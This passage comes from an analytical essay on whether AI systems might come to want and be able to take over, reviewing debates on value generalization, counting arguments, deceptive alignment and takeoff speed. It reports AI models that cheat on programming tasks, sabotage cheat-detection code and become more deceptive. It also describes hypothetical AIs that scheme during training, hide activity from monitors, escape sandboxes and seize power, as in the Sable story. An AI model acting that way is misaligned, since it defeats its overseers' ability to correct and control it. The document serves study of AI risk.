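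Pope also rejects the lesson about values drawn from human evolution, because each modern brain learns from birth in modern conditions. Comparing modern people with ancestral people therefore means comparing separate training runs, not one trained system moved to a new environment. In this view, a developer who wanted to reproduce evolution's result would have to build a learner whose objective did not include human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and then leave it unsupervised.

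Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope's explanation is incomplete. He argues that to make progress, people must tell good ideas from bad ones and keep building on the good ones, as well as pass ideas on. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data.

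In a different story, from Byrnes, a designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago, intending them to spread their genes. She gives them a liking for sweet food and an interest in exploring, checks that they do well in Africa, and goes away. When she returns today, she finds ice cream and video games. The drives she installed still work, but people have used their skills to create options she never tested. An AI able to invent things would likewise create its own unfamiliar situations, and its developers might be as surprised as Ev. The argument doesn't depend on the bottleneck Pope describes, because people kept transforming their world long after culture had removed it.

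Some writers think Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans are numerous and most still want children. Byrnes replies that it depends on what she wanted. If people one day replaced DNA with a better molecule, she might consider her aim fulfilled or ruined, and her original design would not settle which. AI developers could likewise discover that they had never specified what they meant.

The disagreement is now less about prehistory than about what AI can do without people to sort its ideas. When Byrnes wrote the essay, no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, and he thought public models lacked the full cycle of producing, selecting and accumulating ideas. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This is strong evidence that skills can go well beyond the training examples, at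 least where software can check every step of a proof. Software can't check military strategy or the running of a company this way, so the proofs are weaker evidence about the skills a takeover would need.

For his more practical claim, Pope listed eight alignment methods, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ratios of data to model size. He expected no advance to make any method fail catastrophically, and suggested testing each method against each advance. One objection is that these advances were small, and that the worry is about larger changes. Pope himself was more concerned about AI that repeatedly refines its own training data, because a model's values come much more from its data than from its architecture.

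### Whether judging is easier than doing

Millidge (2024) argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that values generalize further than skills, the opposite of Soares's conclusion. The central idea is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and small children know what they want long before they can get it. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one (an example adapted from Byrnes).

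Millidge finds the same pattern in AI training. Developers who train a model on human feedback often use a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It can be as simple as one extra layer on top of the main network, and it works well without much effort. Language models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people write about values constantly. And a reward model can safely score uncertain outcomes as bad, whereas an AI trying to achieve something difficult has to handle uncertainty in exactly the right way.

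This is a reason to lower the estimates of both takeover ability and takeover motive. Millidge thinks that acting coherently in the real world over long periods is fundamentally harder than understanding that world, and cites the struggles of AI agents as evidence. Agents have become much better since 2024, so that evidence is weaker now, but the claim about judgement doesn't depend on it.

The main problem with the claim is that an AI can judge what people value without caring about it, just as a con artist may understand a victim's hopes very well. Most of Millidge's evidence is about AI's understanding of human values, which Soares already expected. Millidge acknowledges that it isn't clear how to instil values in the parts of an AI that act from learned habit rather than by explicit planning. An AI might also search for outcomes that its reward model wrongly rates as good, particularly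 if it is much more capable than the reward model.

An AI can get high ratings from human raters by fooling them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that raters may not recognize good values when they see them. A sincere AI would sometimes tell people what they didn't want to hear, so it might score lower than one that flatters them.

Even so, Millidge's argument weakens the premise that nothing corrects an AI's values, because a good judge could correct an AI that consulted it before every important action. But developers would have to build that judge and make sure the AI kept following its judgments, whereas an AI can learn from a failed plan without any effort from them.

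Byrnes traces much of the dispute to different assumptions about supervision. If people review each discovery an AI makes, they can judge the new options it opens up, and their preferences can guide the AI beyond what they know how to do themselves. If the AI works alone for months, its original motivation has to survive everything it learns. Byrnes expects companies to want an AI that works alone, because a chief executive who needed approval for every new idea would be of little use. He leans towards pessimism but doesn't consider failure certain.

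### Counting possible goals

Another argument that training will miss the intended values is that it could produce many other goals instead. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. For example, only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligent AI will probably have one that isn't.

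Carlsmith examined this reasoning in *Scheming AIs* (2023). An AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well in training and pursue that goal later, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs a more specific kind of motivation. Carlsmith preferred a loose version of this argument to a strict count, which would treat every goal as equally likely. He argued that because many goals would lead to scheming, it deserves substantial probability unless there is a particular reason to think that training avoids them all. Overall, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train AI to pursue goals and the AI is sophisticated enough to scheme.

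Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that deep learning doesn't work. Among the possible networks that fit a set of labeled photographs, those that memorize the set and label new photographs at random far outnumber those that label new photographs correctly. Yet trained networks usually do well on new photographs. Training clearly doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data, so the number of bad possibilities is little evidence of how likely they are.

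This defeats the strict count. The looser version still holds in a weaker form, because training may favour some bad goals for the same reason it favours good labels. Training tends to find solutions simpler than memorizing thousands of photographs, but "get a high score" may also be simpler than "do what the developers meant". The argument then depends on which solutions training prefers, and we can't learn that by counting them.

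A small experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco and colleagues, offers evidence for each side. The researchers trained an AI on a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. Its skills had carried over, but the intended goal had not. The researchers made this failure much rarer by placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels. That fix was easy once they knew which two goals the AI might be confusing, but developers of a general AI would have to guess the important confusions in advance.

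### Whether training depends on its path

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger tries to work out which solutions training tends to find. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue some other goal later. Hubinger thinks researchers understand training's tendencies too poorly to settle on one account of them, so he considers two.

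If training is highly path-dependent, the final model depends heavily on the order in which it learned things. *Distillation of "How likely is deceptive alignment?"* explains that such a model picks up a proxy goal, a rough substitute for the intended one, early in training. The result then depends on whether further training improves the proxy until it matches what the developers wanted before the model comes to understand that it is in training. If the model understands this first, it has a reason to behave well in order to protect the proxy, and because it behaves well, training stops changing the proxy.

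If path dependence is low, every training run ends with much the same kind of model, whatever happened along the way. Hubinger concludes that a preference for simplicity would then favour deception, because a model with good values needs a detailed description of those values, while a deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal and work out what its trainers want from its general knowledge of the world. One objection is that the deceptive model still needs an accurate idea of what its trainers want and a way to look it up, so a model that used that same idea as its goal would be about as simple.

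Path dependence can affect skills as well as values. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a small language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar kinds of sentence, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on one unfamiliar kind, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Ordinary tests therefore missed large differences in how the copies generalized. Today's much larger models may be more uniform.

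If path dependence is low, a company that carefully studies one model's goals also learns a lot about the next model trained the same way. But a method that produces bad goals produces them every time. The resulting models might also find it easier to cooperate in a takeover because they share the same goals, so ability would rise along with motive. If path dependence is high, some training runs turn out better than others, and developers can discard the bad ones if they can recognize them. A bad model is also more likely to be among models that don't share its goals and might report it.

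### What training experiments have found

Researchers have tested how far trained behaviour spreads, but only in models weaker than the AI Soares describes. None of those models had a real opportunity to take over the world. The experiments are therefore evidence about how values generalize at current skill levels, but only indirect evidence about what would happen after a sharp left turn.

The most surprising result is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. They then asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some said AI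 should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

The wider misalignment depended on the apparent reason for the bad code. In another version, the person in each example asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. A model trained on these examples wrote the same code but showed almost no wider misalignment. Training seems to have taught the models something about what kind of assistant would write such code, as well as how to write it.

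This counts against the idea that a network's faults are separate local habits. The values carried over remarkably far, but they were the wrong values, so the result doesn't straightforwardly support the claim that values fail to carry over. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of activity inside such models that was linked to immoral characters in the training text. Strengthening it produced more misaligned answers, and weakening it produced fewer. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour.

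Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code experiment, describes related research on "persona vectors". By comparing a model's internal activity with and without a trait such as maliciousness, researchers can find a pattern that corresponds to the trait. They can then monitor or reduce it, though the pattern doesn't capture everything the model has learned about evil. If this method worked on more capable AI, developers could correct its values without relying on judgments of its behaviour, which would weaken one of Soares's premises.

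Emergent misalignment can also arise from reinforcement learning on realistic tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks Anthropic had used in its own training, where the cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in other settings. When asked to help with code for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training in a chat format then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there prevented most of the misbehaviour from spreading to other settings, much as giving a legitimate reason for requesting insecure code had done.

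At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026). They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They then compared it with a model given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The model trained with the new data did better on 44 of 53 tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

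In a stricter version, the new conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. The model trained on the full range of subjects also kept more of its good behaviour when the researchers later trained it to give unsafe medical answers. These results are evidence against the premise that intended values don't carry over, at least to new subjects and under moderate pressure. They don't show whether the values would survive if the model discovered much better ways to get what it wants.

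The study also offers a rough check on Yudkowsky's claim that alignment, unlike intelligence, has no simple core. If alignment had such a core, a model that did well on one alignment test should usually do well on others. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between tests was only about 0.11, on a scale where 1 means two tests rank the models identically. This was more than chance would produce, and a single factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% by chance. So good behaviour in these models seems to have a common source, but a weak one. Poor tests could make the correlation look weaker than it is.

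The content of training may matter more than its resemblance to the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes experiments on older versions of the company's Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a temptation. Training on stories of AI behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

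Training on near-copies of the test taught the model to pass it, as Soares would expect. But training that dealt with the reasons for good behaviour carried over to a different kind of situation, which is harder to reconcile with his view that no amount of ordinary training addresses the problem. The test was fictional, however, and a more capable model might recognize it as a test.

Jack Lindsey wrote in December 2026, in the Anthropic interpretability team's *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment and not a measurement, but it comes from people who study what training changes inside the company's models, and it supports the premise that the intended values often fail to carry over.

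It gives less support to the rest of Soares's argument. He expects a capable AI to develop strong aims of its own that override its training, but training that changes behaviour in only a few contexts may leave the model mostly unchanged elsewhere. The estimate of motive then depends on what the model was like before that training, including any values it had learned from human text.

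## What a sharp jump in capability would change

The models in those experiments could not have taken over the world. Whether the results also apply to an AI capable of takeover depends partly on how gradually AI improves. If it improves in small steps, researchers can repeat the experiments on each new model and see when the results start to change. A sharp jump would take away that chance and would also leave defenders unprepared.

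### Jumps, speed and feedback loops

People use "fast takeoff" loosely for three things. A sharp jump is a rise in capability far above the earlier trend, with few or no intermediate systems. A fast takeoff, strictly speaking, is a short transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, whether or not the path is smooth. In a feedback loop, AI does AI research and produces better AI, which then does the research better still.

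Progress can be fast without any jump. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The post discusses Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year.

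A feedback loop can make a takeoff fast but still smooth. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double in capability, then 6 months to double again, then 3, and so on. In theory, it would double infinitely many times within two years. It would still pass through every level of capability, but spend less and less time at each.

A loop can also fizzle out. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a simple model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computer chips:

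dA/dt = kA^γ

A is the efficiency of AI software, k is a constant, and γ (gamma) measures how much better software speeds up further research. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if γ is above 1 (γ = 2 gives the halving in the example), and more time if γ is below 1. Researchers have tried to estimate γ for software. The estimate for computer chess, which has the best data, was slightly below 1. The typical estimate for four other fields was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model leaves out the need to run experiments, which would slow the loop, and the growing supply of chips, which would speed it up.

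Rapid progress doesn't need this loop either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade even without it.

DeepMind's safety plan assumes that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but it makes no assumption about how they rise over time. If AI takes over the research, research effort could increase sharply, and capability with it. Capability might then appear to jump when plotted against time, but it would still be on trend when plotted against effort.

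The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project maps disagreements about AI risk. Its *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* splits the subject of a sharp jump in capability into four questions about AI that can do almost all the information-processing work people do in the economy. The table gives the project's 2021 reading of the views of Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and a typical sceptic.

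| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will capability jump around this level, apart from any self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will a feedback loop eventually make progress explosive? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, after doublings of about a year | Doubling every few weeks or months | Doubling over years or longer |
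| Will many comparable systems share the capability? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected a feedback loop and explosive growth. They disagreed about whether a jump would come first and whether one system would end up far ahead of the rest.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about

The two argued about this in writing in September 2021. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in each field. Poor coding assistants would come first, then slightly better ones, and they would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. He thought AI would overtake human researchers roughly when it improved AI as fast as they did, so the next doubling would take about a year rather than weeks.

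Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program whose skill at the board game Go broke the earlier trend. Christiano replied that trends break this way when a large laboratory enters a field previously led by individual programmers. He argued that by the time AI could transform the world, companies would have invested trillions of dollars in it, and that it is hard to get far ahead in an industry like that.

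Yudkowsky granted that every advance has precursors but denied that the precursors have a proportional effect on the world. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's impact. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grows if each produces 1.001. He expected the economy to grow at its usual rate until AI suddenly killed everyone.

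One of his examples, which concerns motive as well as ability, is an AI that has a reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, because its operators would catch it, but has a reason to act once it can hide everything. Its skill at hiding may improve smoothly, perhaps over only a few hours, but its behaviour changes all at once. The same happened in the earlier numerical example, where an AI with fixed values attempted a takeover once its chance of success passed 73%. So a smooth rise in capability doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in bad behaviour that people could notice and respond to.

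Christiano's argument is stronger against the possibility of one company getting far ahead, because heavy investment gives rivals the means to copy or match an advance. It is less reassuring about a threshold that every company's AI crosses at around the same time.

### How a jump raises takeover ability

If AI capability jumps, one project will presumably reach the new level first and have no equal for a while. According to the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project's *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, the leading project may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralize any opposition, before competitors catch up. Governments, laws and other AI systems might stop it, but other AI systems can do so only if they are nearly as capable.

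The simplest way for the leading project to gain such an advantage is to outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. Suppose it starts with 1% of the world's output and everyone else's output stays constant. It needs between six and seven doublings to pass half of the total. A seven-month lead is enough if its output doubles every month, but it needs a lead of more than six years if its output doubles every year. If a jump first makes the project ten times as productive, the number of doublings falls by half. These figures are invented, but they show how a jump can create a lead that a fast takeoff then makes much larger.

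A takeover might need far less than half the world's output. Hitler gained control of Germany mainly through political manipulation, and Napoleon built his Grande Armée while conquering Europe, not beforehand. The project therefore leaves the size of the necessary advantage very uncertain.

If AI progresses gradually, defenders improve too. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that as AI becomes more powerful, a society of people working with AI gets better at defending itself and at research on controlling AI. Gradual progress also lets companies prepare for specific dangers. For example, before models become able to steal their own weights (the numbers that determine how they behave), DeepMind plans to strengthen the sandboxes in which they run.

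DeepMind thinks such preparation can still work despite some surprises, as long as they are not too large, frequent or general. A jump from useless to moderately good at a task is manageable, because a takeover would need long plans in which every step works reliably. A leap in one skill, such as hacking, is also manageable if weakness in other skills still limits the model. A leap in every skill at once would raise takeover ability the most, because it would leave no such weakness.

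A change in capability can also look like a jump to the outside world but not to the developers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that rapid gains may happen inside a laboratory before it releases anything. The laboratory's researchers might see ten intermediate models while banks, hospitals and armies see none. The outside world's defences would then be as unprepared as after a true jump, though the developers would have had a chance to study the models' goals. Secrecy can therefore raise the estimate of takeover ability more than the estimate of motive.

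AI could also take over without a sharp jump in capability or a single leading system. In one of the project's scenarios, many misaligned systems spread through the economy, come to seek influence and together take power from people who have grown dependent on them. Having many comparable AIs protects humanity only if some of them side with humans, so this protection against AIs' ability to take over depends on their motives.

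### How a jump could raise takeover motive

A sharp jump in capability doesn't itself give an AI bad goals, but it makes them harder for developers to discover and correct. In *takes on takeoff*, Leo Gao lists ways this could happen. By far the most important, in Gao's view, is that alignment methods that worked before the jump may stop working after it. Research done beforehand may also not transfer, and its apparent success may make people complacent. There may be little or no time between the first serious warning and disaster. Any method in which an AI supervises a slightly smarter one fails if the next AI is much smarter.

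How much of researchers' knowledge about earlier AIs still applies after a jump depends on the kind of jump. A new technique, or an old one that suddenly starts working with more computing power, might produce an AI that thinks differently from its predecessors, so that little of that knowledge still applies. But a jump might also come from more of the same kind of thinking passing some threshold. Gao suggests that some properties of the earlier systems might then persist, and alignment methods could rely on them.

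*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes one method that a large enough jump in capability would break. Developers put an AI in a weak sandbox inside a stronger one, with a shutdown button between the two, and give the AI the objective of pressing it. An AI that becomes able to escape the inner sandbox shuts itself down, which warns developers before anyone builds one that could escape both. This works only if developers test an AI that can escape the inner sandbox but not the outer one. After a large enough jump, the first AI able to reach the button can also escape the outer sandbox. The method also requires that the AI really has the intended objective and that people heed the warning.

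The effect of a jump on motive also depends on how values generalize. Someone who expects an AI's intended values to carry over to new situations by default will think that most systems will have acceptable goals after a jump, even if no one has had time to check. Someone who expects values to fail in unfamiliar conditions will consider a jump much worse, because it creates those conditions suddenly and leaves no chance to fix the values. Each belief therefore increases the other's effect on estimates of takeover motive.

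### The argument that there is only one critical try

In September 2025, a dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, tested whether the case for bad motives needs a jump at all. The book argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its main premises are:

1. AI will eventually surpass humans at almost every mental task.
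2. Developers grow AI by training it and don't understand the result well enough to specify its goals.
3. Training an AI to succeed gives it goals of its own, and these will differ from what the developers wanted.
4. Power is useful for almost any goal, so the AI will want it and will see humanity as a rival and a threat.
5. Humanity has only one chance to get the goals right, because the first failure would be fatal.

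The authors also think it is clear that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. They call for a worldwide halt to research that could lead to a superintelligence.

The fifth premise seems most likely to depend on a sharp jump in capability. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, in the book's online supplement, explains that developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must still hold afterwards, when conditions are different. No number of experiments on weaker systems can thoroughly test their methods under those later conditions.

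In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that this assumes current AI is too different from superintelligence for us to learn anything about superintelligence by studying it. She argued that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, humanity will have more than one chance. She found it hard to believe that, without "some radical discontinuity", doom is certain or every attempt to prevent it must fail.

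Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the first four premises don't depend on the speed of takeoff, and neither does the fifth. If astronomers spot a killer asteroid late, humanity gets one attempt to deflect it. Earlier spaceflight is useful experience, but a miss kills everyone. Harms likewise welcomed a long period of practice on weaker AI and thought it would probably make people better at alignment, but this practice would be on easier goals and wouldn't give them an extra attempt at the real one.

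Harms also pointed to the story in the middle of the book, in which an AI called Sable takes over. The authors kept Sable from improving itself much until after it had won, to show that the argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion.

In the comments, Collier accepted that her review had used too extreme a term, but she kept the narrower claim that the book needs a large gap between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. In the book's scenario, Sable's developers leave it to think overnight, and by morning it has a successful escape plan, a desire to carry it out and a way of thinking that its monitors can't read. Collier wrote that without such a gap, the book's case might be plausible but would not be certain. Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove certainty.

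Another commenter argued that Sable's abilities were not new in kind, because earlier versions had thought about avoiding retraining but were not capable enough to manage it. Real models also combine several advances at once. For example, GPT-5 had tools, reinforcement learning on long reasoning and large amounts of AI-written training data, none of which GPT-4 had to the same extent. Collier answered that if Sable is just a stronger version of earlier models, what developers learned from controlling those models should help them control Sable.

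This point is the hardest for the book's defenders, because the more Sable resembles earlier models, the more its developers should have learned from those models' failures. The defenders' best answer is that developers have a poor record of learning from such failures. One commenter noted that companies had released models they knew cheated on programming tasks, because they couldn't fix the problem in time. Collier thought most known failures were either fixable or the result of companies' incentives. If so, the danger comes more from haste and carelessness than from any technical barrier, and it could remain high even if progress is smooth.

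In a further exchange, one commenter clarified what "one try" has to mean by defining a "sufficiently critical try" as an attempt to align an AI so powerful that failure means losing control of the world. By this definition, humanity can't fail and try again. A critic must argue either that no such attempt will ever happen, because people will be able to contain each failure, or that humanity will be much better at alignment by the time one does.

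Another commenter took the first option and denied that there would be any single "it" to align. The commenter compared AI to gradual improvements in human genes. No one would build "the superhuman" on a particular day, but enhanced people would slowly gain wealth and office as the technology improved. Control might pass to AI in the same way, with developers correcting mistakes in each new release. The reply was that the point of no return could come long before anyone notices a takeover, for example when the economy has become too dependent on AI for governments to restrain it.

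The claim that there is only one critical try can be true whether capability jumps or grows smoothly, but it supports a high estimate of motive only if the try is hard to prepare for. With smooth progress, the last AI that is safe to test could be almost as capable as the first that isn't, but it would still have different opportunities. It might behave well because it expects a takeover attempt to fail, in which case tests of its behaviour would not reveal what its slightly stronger successor would do.

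### Whether each generation can check the next

In his Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) asked why there should be a sharp divide between AI weak enough to study safely and AI past the point of no return. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier methods to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus suspected that they assume machine intelligence will leap ahead after some threshold, as human intelligence did. Without such a leap, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

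Kraus also objected that the world around Sable hardly changes. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when it finishes training, yet its developers do no real safety testing, no government has meaningful AI rules, and nobody suspects AI when Sable starts a plague. The real proof was made with AI in November 2026, when companies and outside groups such as METR were already testing models for dangerous abilities. This supports Kraus's view that society would change, though testing models is much easier than stopping one that has gone wrong.

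*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how alignment might proceed in gradual steps. People would align an AI about as capable as they are, that AI would align a slightly more capable successor, and so on, so people would never have to align a superintelligence themselves. The work would become harder to check at each step, but the checkers would become more capable too.

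For example, developers might train AI agents to do research projects that would take a human expert 12 months, which people can still check fairly reliably. They would then ask those agents to build a trustworthy system for 24-month projects. Many 12-month agents could work together to judge one 24-month agent, or test it on problems whose answers only they know, such as forecasting events that have already happened.

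The first agents would not need to be safe with unlimited power. They might be able to seize it by sabotaging their successors, but only by disobeying instructions on research tasks much like those in their training. That would test their values less than suddenly being put in charge of an army.

The main objection in the comments is that the plan assumes the first capable agents can be trusted to do alignment research. One commenter noted that Claude models still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, and that software can check a program much more easily than anyone can check whether a change makes an AI more honest. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because the human judges couldn't tell the difference. An AI might similarly produce alignment research that only looks sound. The post concedes that the first capable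 agents might already be scheming.

Errors might also build up along the chain. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on good values, independently of the rest, those values would have only a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations. But the handovers may not be independent, since a sound method could make nearly all of them work and a hidden flaw could make the first few fail. A generation with good values might also repair small errors made by the one before it.

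A fast takeoff would make this plan harder to carry out even without a jump, because twenty careful handovers are easier in ten years than in one. AI could speed up the checking as well as the research, as DeepMind's safety plan requires, but only if developers use enough of it for checking. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models an 18-month takeoff in which a company running at full speed uses half its computing power to make AI more capable and 5% for safety. A related model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), puts the chance of catastrophe in such a takeoff at 75%, or about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These percentages are assumptions taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and the second model also tests 25% in place of 75%. They show that people can believe the risk is very high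 without expecting a jump.

### Which parts of the motive argument need a jump

The claim that developers will have no intermediate systems to learn from requires, by definition, a sharp jump in capability. The claim that supervision must fail because the supervisor is far weaker than the AI also requires one. The strongest claim, that research on current models is nearly useless, requires a jump to a different kind of thinking.

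Other effects require only fast progress. If the whole takeoff lasts a few months, developers may have intermediate systems but no time to study them, and governments may still be debating the first warning when the last one comes. A long, well-timed pause would remove most of this problem, but it would help less with a jump that nobody foresaw.

Other reasons for concern about AI takeover don't depend on a sharp jump in capability. Even if AI improves slowly, developers could fail to understand the goals they are training into it. An AI could also behave well until it expects to win, and no test would have fully reproduced its first real opportunity to take over. Slow progress gives people more time to solve these problems but doesn't guarantee that they will.

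For this reason, whether a sharp jump is a shared crux depends on what else a person believes. Suppose two people both give a jump a 30% chance and put the chance of takeover ability at 70% with a jump and 40% without one. The first agrees with Collier and Kraus that gradual progress would help a lot, and puts the chance of motive at 50% with a jump and 15% without. For this person, the chance of both ability and motive is 14.7%, higher than the 12.5% found by multiplying the average chance of each. Learning that there will be no jump would cut the chance of both to 6%.

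The second person agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, and puts the probability of motive at 95% with a jump and 90% without one. The two methods then give almost the same answer, about 45%. Learning that there will be no jump would still lower the risk to 36%, but almost entirely because AI would be less able to take over.

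## Whether capability has risen smoothly or in jumps

Any estimate of the chance of a sharp jump in AI capability, whether 30% or 3%, needs a reason behind it, and the obvious source of evidence is the record so far. That record is hard to interpret because the same improvement can look gradual on one measure and sudden on another.

### How small gains become sudden success

If a task has ten steps that must all go right, an AI that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task only 11% of the time, because 0.8 to the tenth power is about 0.11. At 95% per step it finishes 60% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 90% of the time. Longer tasks make this rise in the success rate more abrupt.

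| Success on each step | Success on ten steps | Success on a hundred steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

As an AI slowly improves from good to very good at single steps, it can go from failing the hundred-step task nearly every time to usually succeeding, perhaps within a few models. The same progress can therefore be accurately described as smooth or sudden, depending on which task is tracked.

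The table assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the AI can't fix its mistakes, though real agents often can. Suppose an AI that gets 5% of steps wrong learns to catch and fix four out of five of its errors. Its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and its chance of finishing the ten-step task rises from 60% to 90%, even though it makes as many errors on the first try as before.

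### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic was behind an argument about earlier language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collected dozens of examples. In one, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, and the score climbed steeply once the model was large enough. If abilities arrive this way, tests of today's models are a poor guide to what the next one will do.

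Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent jumps in ability to how tests are scored. Two ways of marking answers accounted for more than 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rated the correct option highest. When the researchers instead measured how far GPT-3's sums were from the right digits, the improvement was gradual. Asking many more questions showed that the small models' scores were very low but not zero. The researchers also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by marking them harshly.

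Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains, though they doubted that it explained every case. Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of them, and their result helps forecasters, who can look for finer measures that give earlier warning. But all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes correct, because some tasks have no partial success, such as a bank transfer with one wrong digit or a takeover that an AI only mostly completes.

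### METR's task-length measure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI on each task six times and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can mark the result.

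An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. So even when average performance improves smoothly, an AI may go from always failing a particular task to always completing it.

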